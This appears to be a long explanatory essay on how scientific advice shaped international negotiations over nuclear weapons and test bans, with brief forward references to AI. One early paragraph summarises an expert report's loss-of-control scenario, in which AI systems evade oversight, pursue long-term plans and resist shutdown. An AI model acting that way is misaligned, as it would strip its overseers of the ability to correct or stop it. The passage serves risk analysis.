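# Scientific advice in international decisions on catastrophic technologies, from the atomic bomb to AI

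## What part can science play in an international negotiation?

Since 1945 governments have negotiated over nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, the ozone layer, the climate and, most recently, artificial intelligence. In each case the negotiators depended on scientists to tell them what a technology could do and whether anyone could check that states were complying with a limit on it. Scientific advice here means the facts, estimates and judgements that experts, who have no vote, give to the people who make or run an agreement between states. Political scientists have disagreed for decades about whether this advice changes what states agree to or mostly lends authority to decisions that governments would have made anyway.

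### Existential and catastrophic risks

A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a global scale, whether or not humanity could recover. Existential risk is a narrower term. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applies it to anything that threatens the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. In 2022, the US Congress adopted a narrower definition in the U.S. Code, where existential risk covers only human extinction and global catastrophic risk covers events that would significantly harm or set back civilization worldwide. A permanent collapse of civilization without human extinction would therefore count as existential only under Bostrom's definition.

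Some critics think that even Bostrom's wider definition leaves out too much. His 2002 essay *Existential Risks* classed a world war fought with conventional weapons as an "endurable" risk, because humanity could eventually recover. He added that endurable does not mean acceptable, but *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, still objects that he set the threshold needlessly high and gave mass suffering a lower priority. This dispute matters less to a negotiator than to a philosopher, because a treaty that prevents a nuclear war does so whether or not the survivors would have rebuilt.

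Nuclear war illustrates the difference between a catastrophic risk and an existential one. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the greatest difference between peace and the 99% war, but he held that the difference between the two wars is far greater, because killing the last 1% would also prevent all the history that would have followed. The 99% war is a catastrophe by any definition, but it is existential only if the survivors could never recover.

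A recent example involving engineered pathogens is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms that scientists would build from mirror-image versions of the molecules that all known life uses. Immune systems might fail to recognise them, and the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) reports fears that they could cause disease in people, animals and plants.

For AI, the usual example is loss of control, in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarises the view of an international group of experts that the danger would arise if systems became able to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist attempts to shut them down. The experts differ widely on how likely that is.

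### Where science enters, and who carries it

There are four stages at which science can enter a negotiation, and it does a different job at each.

First, someone has to put the danger on the agenda. Diplomats seldom discover a new hazard themselves, so the warning tends to come from people close to the technology. Mirror bacteria are a clear example. In December 2024, as Think Global Health's *Mirror Life* recounts, a group that included two Nobel laureates warned against building organisms that some of its own members had spent years working towards. The group thought construction was still 10 to 30 years away. A warning that early helps because few people have much to lose yet, but it also lets busy officials leave the problem to their successors.

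Scientists also help set the terms of an agreement. Negotiators need to limit something they can count or measure, such as warheads, the explosive force of a test, tonnes of a chemical, or perhaps the computing power used to train an AI model. Scientists propose these quantities and work out what a limit at a given level would prevent. Their choices are not entirely neutral, because a ceiling on one kind of weapon favours states that rely on another. Skilled delegations quickly recognise which technical definition suits them.

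Negotiators rely on science most for verification, the methods by which parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. A more sensitive monitoring system catches smaller violations but also flags more innocent events. Scientists can estimate the rates of missed violations and false alarms, but they cannot settle how many missed violations a government should accept, because that depends on what a cheat would gain from a small violation and how much the government wants the treaty. Two sides can easily end up arguing about instruments when they actually disagree about how much risk to accept.

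Finally, agreements go out of date as science advances. A list of forbidden substances covers only what chemists knew when the diplomats signed it, and a limit on computing power restricts less once programmers can do more with the same machines. Someone has to follow the science and tell the parties when the text needs updating.

Advice reaches governments through several channels, which differ mainly in who appoints the scientist and who receives the advice. An individual scientist can write to a minister or go to the press and is free to say anything, but may be ignored. An adviser inside a delegation sees secret papers and is listened to by the negotiator, but the other side knows that the adviser works for its rival. In a joint expert group, rival governments name specialists to settle a technical question together during the negotiation. Their conclusions can bind both sides, which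 no national study could do, if their instructions leave them room to agree.

A standing advisory body is a permanent group of scientists attached to a treaty or an international organisation, and it is well suited to the work of updating. Assessment panels are larger and usually slower. They produce scientific assessments, which are formal reviews for decision-makers of what experts know, what they dispute and how sure they are. Governments are much more involved in the text of some panels than others. Government delegates approve the UN climate panel's summaries sentence by sentence. For the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative to an advisory panel, but the experts kept full discretion over the content.

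The least official channel is the track-two meeting, where private individuals from rival states talk without authority to negotiate and then inform those who have it. Participants can try out ideas that an official could not voice without seeming to concede something. The weakness is that their influence depends on whom they know at home.

### Five accounts of how advice works

The simplest account is the linear model, in which scientists establish the facts and governments then make policy from them. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) describes the extreme form of this model in order to criticise it. In that form, researchers work behind a wall that keeps politics out, peers review the results, and the finished report goes over the wall to the decision-makers. If the linear model is right, agreement on the facts should bring agreement on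 policy, and more research should resolve deadlock.

The linear model works well enough for some technical questions, but badly where people want different things. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, an essay from the Society for Social Studies of Science, gives the example of the dispute over Bjørn Lomborg's climate writings, in which scientists attacked his errors and the argument about what sort of world people want to live in got lost. Under the linear model, an opponent who disagrees about values has to be seen as having got the science wrong.

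The political scientist Peter Haas gave experts a more active part. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Members may come from different disciplines, but they have four things in common:

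- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes the problem, and so about which policies would help
- standards for judging whether a claim in their field holds up
- a shared policy enterprise, that is, a set of practices which they direct at the problem in the belief that people will be better off for it

A government turns to specialists when it is uncertain, either because success depends on what other states choose or because it can only partly estimate the consequences of acting. The specialists explain how they think the process works and what would follow from a given step, and officials begin to reason from that explanation. If members of the same network are advising several governments, those governments may converge on a policy. If members also take posts in ministries and international secretariats, their influence can outlast the crisis that brought them in.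 Haas would therefore expect experts to matter most where leaders are unsure and the experts agree. He notes that where experts split into factions, politics has tended to decide the policy.

The information he has in mind excludes guesses about other states' intentions, a restriction that matters a lot for arms control. A physicist can estimate whether instruments would detect a violation, but whether a rival intends to commit one is a different kind of question, and often the one that worries a head of government.

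Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology studies, doubts that knowledge and politics can be separated. She uses the term co-production for the idea, set out in *States of Knowledge* (2004), that how people know and represent the world is inseparable from how they choose to live in it. In an interview with Future Earth, *To be inclusive, you need more voices* (2014), she distinguishes a weak form of co-production from a strong one. In the weak form, people work together to produce knowledge that they will trust because they helped to make it. In the strong form, they are also building a picture of the world as they want it to be.

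For a treaty, this suggests looking at decisions that seem purely technical. When experts decide what counts as a weapon, or which AI systems are dangerous enough to inspect, they are also deciding whose laboratories will be inspected. Jasanoff's view leads us to expect that the political order will shape the science, and that the science will keep shaping institutions long after the report is published. It is harder to say what evidence would count against this view. Co-production is more useful for noticing these influences than for predicting which advice will succeed.

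Roger Pielke is more interested in what the individual adviser should do. Pielke (2007), in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the last chapter of his book *The Honest Broker*, argues that scientists have a choice about how they engage, and that the choice has consequences. He distinguishes four roles:

- the pure scientist, who does research and stays out of the decision
- the science arbiter, who answers factual questions that a decision-maker puts
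- the issue advocate, who tries to narrow the choice, often to a single option
- the honest broker, who lays out the options and sometimes adds new ones

The scheme rests on two ideas. The first, which a review in American Scientist explains, concerns democracy. Experts are either one more interest group pressing its case or people whose job is to make the choices clear to those who decide. The second concerns the place of science in society. Where uncertainty is high and values clash, answering factual questions will not settle the matter, and an adviser who wants to take part has to advocate or broker.

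Pielke worries about the "stealth issue advocate", who presses for a policy while claiming only to report the science. He doesn't object to open advocacy, but he expects the stealth kind to draw science into the political fight and make advisers lose their authority. In a later series of posts under the same title, Pielke adds that arbitration and honest brokering are very hard for one person and work best in committees, since nobody knows everything relevant and everyone has biases. That seems right, though in a negotiation someone still has to choose the committee's members.

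Cash and colleagues propose three tests of advice. Advice is credible if people believe it, relevant (their word is "salient") if it answers the decision-maker's question in time, and legitimate if people accept that it was produced fairly. All three depend on the audience's judgement, so a report can pass with one government and fail with another. People without the training to check the science judge its credibility by who took part and which organisation stands behind it.

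They predict that advice which falls below the threshold on any one test will probably fail, however well it does on the others. One of their examples is the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which addressed questions that held little interest for the parties to the biodiversity convention and was largely ignored by them. The tests are awkward to apply because doing better on one can mean doing worse on another. The answers become more relevant when officials help frame the questions, but outsiders may then suspect political interference. Without officials, the scientists may answer questions that nobody asked.

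*Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* applies the scheme to standing committees on health, with "quality" in place of credibility. But Cash and colleagues developed it from cases in water management, farm research, El Niño forecasting and fisheries, where no one had to hide information from a military rival. We therefore need to look at the historical record to see how far the tests hold for weapons.

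### Do states only hear what suits them?

Realists, who explain what states do by power and interest, argue that governments already know what they want, quote the scientists who support it and ignore the rest. On this view, most of the apparent influence of scientists comes from governments choosing which ones to cite. Haas himself reports a good deal of evidence for the realists' position. Earlier studies of American policy had found that scientists' influence was slight and short-lived, and research on technical cooperation between states had found governments no more willing to give up autonomy there than in matters of security.

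He replies that the objection holds only if leaders already know which policy serves them. Under real uncertainty they may not, especially after a crisis has upset their routines. A leader who cannot tell which course is in the national interest, or even in his own, has no settled preference for the advice to support. He may also find it hard to take a question back once he has handed it to specialists.

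In the same special issue, *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) challenges realism on security, the theory's central subject. Adler argues that an American epistemic community had a key role in spreading the idea of nuclear arms control internationally. The community was not very united, but its several factions had enough in common to stand together against their rivals, which suggests that experts can be influential without complete agreement.

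Still, Haas concedes that how far states follow any network of experts depends strongly on the distribution of power. In one case in the special issue, the economic settlement after the Second World War, experts could agree only in areas away from political conflict. Later evidence is fairly thin. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, observes that the concept had evolved little beyond the original volume and that most studies looked at scientists in single cases. From a single success, it is hard to tell whether scientists persuaded a government or the government chose scientists who already agreed with it. The evidence for persuasion is stronger when a government changes its position after the advice arrives, while its power and its rivals stay much the same. It also helps to compare countries where the experts were active with countries where they were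 not.

### What sets these risks apart

Much of this theory came from studying problems that scientists could observe and discuss openly, but with catastrophic technologies they often can do neither.

Scientists have no past cases from which to calculate the risk of these catastrophes, as insurers do for house fires. Bostrom describes the new technological risks as threats that humanity has no track record of surviving, and says that no rigorous method can give them precise probabilities. Even a reassuring calculation may be wrong. To illustrate Bostrom's argument with made-up numbers, suppose an analysis puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the analysis is seriously flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds a one in a million chance of disaster, a thousand times the original estimate.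 Governments also face what writers on AI call the evidence dilemma, in which acting before the evidence is clear may be wasteful and waiting for it may be too late.

Secrecy is another difference. Scientists normally test a claim by letting rivals challenge it, but they cannot do that when a state has classified the data or a company keeps it private. Haas's communities depend on shared standards of proof, which are of limited use when a network's members are not allowed to see the same evidence.

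Most of the knowledge is also dual-use, meaning it has both peaceful and harmful uses. A ban broad enough to prevent misuse may also stop valuable research, and a detailed public warning can teach people how to cause the harm it describes.

The people who best understand a weapon or a frontier AI system (one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its time) often work for its builder. Cash and colleagues note that audiences discount findings they believe were shaped by someone's interests. Independent scientists avoid that suspicion but may never have seen the technology they are assessing. Insiders sometimes gain credibility by speaking against their own work, but an advisory system cannot depend on their doing so. For example, Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that recipients of a three-million-dollar American grant, awarded in 2019 to build mirror cells, helped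 write the warning on mirror bacteria.

### How governments set advice aside

Advice can fail because it was poor. It can also be perfectly sound and go nowhere, and this happens in several ways:

- Secrecy: officials withhold the data, or the advice itself, from people who could check it or act on it.
- Narrow mandates: a government asks its experts a question so small that no answer could disturb the policy, or forbids them to discuss the choice that matters.
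- Rival experts: opponents of a finding recruit scientists who dispute it, so that decision-makers can pick the view they prefer. The dispute may be perfectly genuine, which is what makes the tactic hard to spot.
- Demands for certainty: officials treat any remaining doubt as a reason to wait, and ask for a standard of proof that the subject cannot supply.
- Removal of advisers: a government dismisses them, withdraws their access to secrets, declines to reappoint them or closes their office.
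- Outright refusal: decision-makers hear the advice, understand it and choose otherwise. They may have good reasons, since they answer for costs and dangers that lie outside the scientists' question.

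## Why did the atomic scientists' advice not lead to international control of the bomb?

Between 1944 and 1954 the physicists who built the atomic bomb faced nearly all of these obstacles. Before the weapon had been tested, some of them warned that no country could keep it to itself for long and that only international control would prevent an arms race. They used "international control" to mean regulating atomic weapons, and the materials and industry behind them, through a treaty or an international organisation. For a few months in 1946, American policy was based on a plan that a physicist had largely drafted. But no agreement was close when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

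### Bohr's appeal to Roosevelt and Churchill

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who had advised the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). He wanted the United States to tell the Soviet Union, then an ally, about the project and to begin talks on control. His memorandum to Roosevelt called for a full exchange of information, cooperation among scientists and some guarantee of common security. It left out how anyone would verify an agreement and what would happen to existing weapons. Bohr cared most about timing, because he thought that an offer made before the bomb existed might build trust, while the same offer made afterwards would look like a threat.

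Churchill thought Bohr "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens. In September 1944, Churchill and Roosevelt met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, and refused in writing to tell the world about the project with a view to an international agreement. The text enclosed with *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)* shows that they chose to keep the matter in "the utmost secrecy" and to continue British-American work on atomic energy after the war. They also ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities. The State Department's printed version omits this third point, but it appears in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), named after the British code word for the project.

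Roosevelt had made this agreement with Churchill without consulting his own science advisers. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944) describes how Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, was called to the White House a few days later without knowing the subject. In his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Bush complained that the president had negotiated with Churchill on post-war relations when the only technical adviser present was Churchill's, Lord Cherwell. On 30 September, after the two leaders had initialled their agreement, Bush and his colleague James Conant sent the Secretary of War their own view, which was close to Bohr's. They wrote that other countries could catch up within four years and that the United States should share the science and accept international inspection.

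### Two groups of scientists, five days apart

The next warning came from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where scientists had worked out how to make plutonium. A committee of seven under the physicist James Franck finished its report on 11 June 1945. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) predicted that the bomb could remain a secret American weapon for a few years at most, because scientists in other countries knew the basic facts, and that an arms race would follow unless governments agreed on control. It argued that such an agreement would need trust, which a surprise attack on a Japanese city would damage. The committee therefore wanted a demonstration first. Vaynman (2005) quotes its request that the government treat the bomb's use as "a problem of long-range national policy rather than military expediency".

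The Interim Committee, the civilian body advising on the bomb, had a scientific panel made up of Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Arthur Compton and Ernest Lawrence. Their *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (16 June 1945) gave the opposite advice from the Chicago scientists on using the bomb. The panel could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, and it recognised an obligation to save American lives. But like the Chicago scientists, the panel wanted the United States to tell the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon before using it, and to invite suggestions on how to cooperate.

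Both groups understood the physics equally well, but they disagreed about what would make Japan surrender and how to weigh a possible future agreement against lives in the current war. The panel's members admitted that they had no special competence in political and military problems, but their answer still settled the matter. According to the US Energy Department's history, published by OSTI, the Interim Committee concurred on 21 June and advised using the bomb as soon as possible and without warning. The committee reduced the panel's advice about the other powers to a suggestion that President Truman mention a new weapon to the Soviets at the Potsdam conference.

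The split among the experts left the decision with the politicians, as Haas would have predicted. It also mattered that the four panel members were answering the government's question, while the Chicago committee was trying to change it. The public learned of the Chicago argument only in 1946, from a censored text that Wellerstein (2012) discusses in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*. The panel soon moved closer to the Chicago committee's position. In the *Letter from the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), the panel told the Secretary of War on 17 August that the nation's safety could not rest mainly on its technical lead and would depend on making future wars impossible.

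### Why inspection alone looked hopeless

In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission, and the United States needed a proposal to present there. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired a committee that gave the task of drafting one to five consultants under David Lilienthal, a public administrator. Oppenheimer, the only nuclear physicist among them, taught the others the subject and wrote much of what became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

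In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously concluded that a system in which states promised not to build bombs and inspectors checked would not work. Producing nuclear power and making a bomb share most of their steps, so an inspector would often be looking at a legal plant and trying to judge what its owner meant to do with the product.

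The practical difficulties were just as bad. Inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine to the weapon and keep track of where a country's scientists worked. A single plant for enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion might need 300 inspectors, who would check people as well as instruments. Inspectors who did no research of their own would fall behind, and would not know how to look for a factory that used a process they had never heard of. Good engineers would not want the job. A government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would also have a reason to cheat.

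The consultants proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own and run everything "intrinsically dangerous", which meant uranium mining, enrichment, plutonium production and research on explosives. A state that opened a uranium mine would then be breaking the law whatever it planned to do with the ore. They argued that it is far easier to find an operation that should not exist than to find out whether a lawful one is being misused. The Authority would also do its own research, which would keep its staff up to date and make the work attractive.

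The physics helped keep international control manageable. Uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, and thorium was useful only to someone who already had uranium. Control could therefore start with these two metals, which occur in high concentrations only in certain geological conditions. The Authority would spread its plants among countries so that no state could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its territory, and other states would have time to respond.

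The consultants may have been too pessimistic about inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957 and now a model for some proposals on AI, inspects plants that states own, which is roughly the arrangement the consultants rejected. It has done better than they expected, although Iraq hid a weapons programme from it until 1991. But the agency began work after several states already had bombs, and it never had to persuade those states to give them up.

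### The claim about denatured fuel

The consultants wanted to leave some reactors to states rather than have the Authority own them all. For this they relied on denaturing, which meant mixing a bomb material with another isotope of the same element, chemically identical but different in weight. The mixture would still run a reactor. Ordinary chemistry could not separate the isotopes, and the consultants wrote that no known method could make the mixture an effective explosive without removing the added one. They expected removal to take a large and skilled effort, and they warned that future discoveries might change what was safe and what was dangerous.

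The State Department released the report on 28 March 1946, and newspaper readers could easily mistake denaturing for a complete solution. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, called together twelve of its leading scientists and technical managers, including Oppenheimer and his fellow consultant Charles Thomas. The State Department (1946) published their more cautious statement on 9 April. They wrote that in some cases denaturing would only make a weapon much weaker. Building a separation plant and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years. If a country might already have such a plant, they thought it unwise to count on even one year's delay.

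Zaidi and Dafoe go further and call denaturing technically impossible. That is fair for plutonium but too sweeping for uranium, since most power stations today run on uranium too dilute to make a practical bomb without further enrichment.

The claim that denaturing would work affected what states could keep under the plan, but the arguments against relying on inspection and for international ownership of mines and enrichment plants did not depend on it. The consultants had estimated that about half of all atomic power might come from "safe" reactors in national or private hands, running on denatured fuel. If denaturing failed, the Authority would have to own or closely supervise nearly all atomic power, and the plan, which already required a great deal of governments, would have required more. Readers could not judge any of this for themselves because, as the twelve admitted, the technical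 facts were secret.

### Baruch, Gromyko and the vote

The consultants left one large matter open, the order of the plan's steps. They knew the United States would not give up its bombs on the first day, and their plan let it go on making them until some later stage. They thought the timetable might determine whether other countries accepted the plan but would not affect whether it worked, so they left the timetable to the diplomats.

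Truman put Bernard Baruch, a financier, in charge of the negotiation. Williams (2005) quotes him telling the UN commission on 14 June 1946 that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead". Baruch kept much of the consultants' design and added automatic punishment for violators, which no Security Council veto could block. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning and destroying the weapons first.

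| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous activities | An international authority owns and runs them, including mines | The authority manages the most dangerous, with a larger role for private firms in mining and refining | States keep them and promise not to make weapons |
| American bombs | Negotiators decide the timing | The United States gives them up once controls and punishments are working | Owners destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
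| Violations | Clear warning signs allow other states to respond | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment", with no veto | Each state punishes offenders under its own laws, and the veto remains |

Each side wanted the other to take the first large risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to a survey of raw materials while the Americans still held their bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, because the United States could have withdrawn during the early stages having given up little. They count the survey among Baruch's changes, but the consultants had already made control of raw materials the Authority's first task, so some of the imbalance predated those changes.

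The commission also asked its Scientific and Technical Committee whether control was feasible. In September 1946 the committee, which included Soviet scientists, replied unanimously that it found nothing in the available scientific facts to suggest that effective control was technically impossible. It took no position on whether control was politically possible, and it recommended no particular system. Experts from rival states had agreed, but on a question that hardly divided their governments. Their finding did not help settle whether inspection or disarmament should come first.

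Scientific advice may have had some effect on the Soviet position. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway describes a letter sent to Moscow on 12 October by Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation. Skobel'tsyn thought the Soviet case was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. Holloway suspects the letter contributed to this change, but he does not take the change as evidence that Stalin wanted an agreement.

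On 30 December the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the plan effectively ended there.

### Which explanation holds up?

Soviet intentions are the most likely explanation. Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the American plan. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb. If he was right, no American wording in 1946 could have produced an agreement. This doesn't quite rule out that Bohr's approach could have worked, since his offer would have come a year before Hiroshima. But Soviet spies were already reporting on the project, and Stalin might well have taken the information and carried on.

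Other historians put more of the blame on Washington. Zaidi and Dafoe cite Shane Maddock, who suggests that Baruch may have designed the plan as an obvious propaganda ploy. Zaidi and Dafoe see a mixture of motives, including Baruch's wish to do more than present somebody else's report. Barton Bernstein, writing in 1974, thought that neither government was ready to take the risks the other required. The American fears were also real. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme, the United States was demobilising fast and saw Soviet troops as a threat to eastern Europe, so it would not give up the bomb until adequate controls were in place.

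The terms made it easier for the Soviets to refuse. The fight over the veto seems especially wasteful because, as Zaidi and Dafoe point out, the only real sanction against a great power would have been the threat of war, with or without a vote. But nobody tested a softer offer, and even the consultants' original plan would have left the Americans with bombs while surveyors looked for Soviet uranium.

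Secrecy did more harm before 1946 than during the negotiations. It kept Bohr's proposal to a handful of people. It also stopped Bush, Conant and the Chicago physicist Leo Szilard from openly challenging Groves, who believed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium ore and would need much longer to build a bomb. The public tended to trust Groves because he was most likely to know the secrets. In a poll of September 1945, about 70% of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90% expected other countries to have it soon. News of Soviet spies in February 1946 made sharing harder to defend. But Lilienthal's consultants had unlimited access to the facts and their plan still failed, so secrecy cannot be the whole explanation.

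There is little evidence that denaturing affected the outcome. The scientists had corrected the claim about it two months before Baruch's speech, and the Soviet objections concerned the veto and the bombs the United States still had.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. That seems right for 1946. Either Stalin's wish for a bomb or the American refusal to disarm first would probably have caused the failure even without Baruch, and better advice could hardly have changed either. Scientists also had less power than their fame suggested. They were unhappy about Baruch's appointment but could not respond effectively because they were not in the small circle around Truman.

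### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–1950

The Soviet test of August 1949 raised the question of whether to respond with a hydrogen bomb. This weapon would use an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion, and designers could in principle make it as powerful as they liked. The US Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the American programme, asked its General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists and engineers chaired by Oppenheimer, for advice. All eight members who attended the committee's meeting at the end of October advised against a crash programme.

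In its 1949 report, the General Advisory Committee gave a determined effort to build the hydrogen bomb a better than even chance of success within five years. It opposed the effort partly for the practical reason that reactors would have to make tritium in place of some of the plutonium needed for ordinary atomic bombs, and the committee wanted more of those. The members put their moral and political arguments in two annexes.

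Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, signed the majority annex. They held that the United States should never build the hydrogen bomb, which they thought might become an instrument of genocide. By holding back, the country could set an example of limits on war. If the Soviet Union built one anyway, American atomic bombs would be a sufficient reply. Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi signed the minority annex. They used stronger language, calling the weapon evil "in any light", but made a more conditional proposal, that the president invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. They added that even without inspectors, existing instruments would very probably detect another power's test.

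Of the two annexes, only theirs amounted to a proposal for negotiation. It also avoided the difficulty that had defeated the 1946 plan, because no country would have had to open its mines or surrender its weapons. But it could not have revealed a secret programme before its first test.

The hydrogen bomb had expert supporters too. The physicists Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez lobbied for it, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff also wanted it. A majority of the Atomic Energy Commission sided with its advisers against it. On 31 January 1950 Truman met for about seven minutes with the three officials he had asked to review the matter. He asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, was told they could, and decided to go ahead. The advisers' report was secret, so the public had heard almost nothing of the case against the bomb.

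The committee's technical forecast proved correct. The design that Teller favoured in 1949 did not work, but in 1951 he and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found one that did, and the United States tested it in November 1952. Whether restraint would have succeeded is still disputed. Herbert York, a weapons physicist who later published the committee's report in *The Advisors* (1976), argued that the United States could have waited safely because its atomic arsenal would have protected it during any Soviet lead. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, thought that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or as stupidity. Sakharov was better placed to judge Stalin, but York's claim was about American safety and can be true even if the Soviet Union would have gone ahead. Truman never proposed the pledge, so nobody found out how the Soviet Union would have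 responded.

### The Oppenheimer hearing

In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. Most of the charges concerned his Communist associations before and during the war, which the government had known about for years, but they also included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. A three-man board held hearings in April and May 1954. It found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing and complained that he had not supported the programme enthusiastically after Truman approved it.

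The commissioners upheld the decision against Oppenheimer by four votes to one on 29 June 1954. They said they were not punishing him for his opinions, and based their decision on his associations and what they called defects of character. Henry Smyth, the only scientist among them, dissented. In 2022 the US Energy Department vacated the decision because the process had been unfair.

Oppenheimer's 1954 security hearing could not have prevented an agreement, because the negotiations had failed years earlier. But it removed from government the physicist who had done the most to design a system of international control, and it showed other advisers that officials might later treat unwelcome advice as a reason to distrust them. A year later, the signatories of the Russell–Einstein Manifesto appealed publicly against nuclear war, from outside any government.

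## How did seismology shape the treaties on nuclear testing?

The public campaign to ban nuclear tests began because of fallout, the radioactive dust that an explosion in the open air scatters downwind. In 1954 the American Bravo test, with the force of 15 million tons of TNT, contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making several others seriously ill. Debris from a Soviet test fell on Japan later that year. Doctors and biologists, who had seen the long-term effects of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs, warned that continued testing would spread radioactive material around the world and cause genetic damage.

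In February 1955 the US Atomic Energy Commission published an account of fallout that critics attacked as a biased defence of testing. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, contrast the chemist Linus Pauling, who predicted more cancer deaths if testing continued, with Edward Teller, who concluded that smoking would shorten lives far more than fallout would. Both could have been right, because a risk that is tiny for each person can still cause thousands of deaths when everyone in the world is exposed to it. In January 1958 Pauling gave the United Nations a petition, signed by more than 9,000 scientists, calling for an international agreement to stop the tests. The petition made a ban harder for governments to ignore, but it did not explain how they could tell whether a rival had stopped testing.

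Monitoring a test ban became much harder in September 1957, when the United States fired Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton device (equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT), deep enough under Nevada to trap all the debris. Underground testing dealt with the fallout, but it also removed the easiest evidence that a test had taken place. Anyone monitoring a ban would now have to rely on the waves that an explosion sends through the earth and distinguish them from those of earthquakes.

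### The Geneva experts, 1958

As in 1946, the Soviet Union wanted a ban first and the United States wanted controls first. In March 1958, just after finishing a large series of tests, the Soviet Union announced it would stop testing if the Americans and British did the same. President Eisenhower replied by proposing a meeting of technical experts. According to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev suspected a delaying tactic and objected that technical experts could not solve political problems.

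Khrushchev gave way in May, partly because of a misunderstanding. Eisenhower had called such studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". The Soviets took this to mean that a treaty would follow, while the Americans meant that the experts would find out whether a treaty was possible.

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. A single Western team from the United States, Britain, France and Canada faced delegations from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania. The physicist James Fisk led the Americans, whose other delegates were Robert Bacher, a moderate supporter of a test ban, and Ernest Lawrence, an opponent. William Penney led the British. The geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov led the Soviet side, which also included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin. The State Department sent only three fairly junior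 observers.

The governments asked the experts whether violations of an agreement to suspend tests could be detected. The experts eventually agreed that sound waves and radioactive debris would reveal tests in the air and the sea, though the Soviets resisted using aircraft to collect the debris. Underground tests were harder to detect, and the only data from a nuclear explosion underground came from the Rainier test.

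*Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* reported that the existing American system was almost certain to detect an underground shot of 10 kilotons or more but could not identify it as nuclear. The experts had one accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the first movement at every distant station should be upwards. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so some stations should record a first movement downwards. The Western experts wanted at least five stations to record a clear first movement for each event.

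How many stations the world needed then depended on the smallest explosion that anyone cared about. For one kiloton, two young American physicists calculated about 650. Fedorov had proposed 100 to 110 posts, supplemented by existing earthquake stations, but the West objected that a host country could falsify its records by switching a few wires. The conference settled on a plan of Penney's, designed for five kilotons:

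- 160 to 170 control posts on land, 60 of them on islands, and about ten ships
- about 30 specialists at each post, with 15 to 20 posts inside the Soviet Union
- correct identification of at least 90% of earthquakes as large as a five-kiloton explosion
- inspection of the sites of events that remained unidentified, which the experts put at 20 to 100 a year

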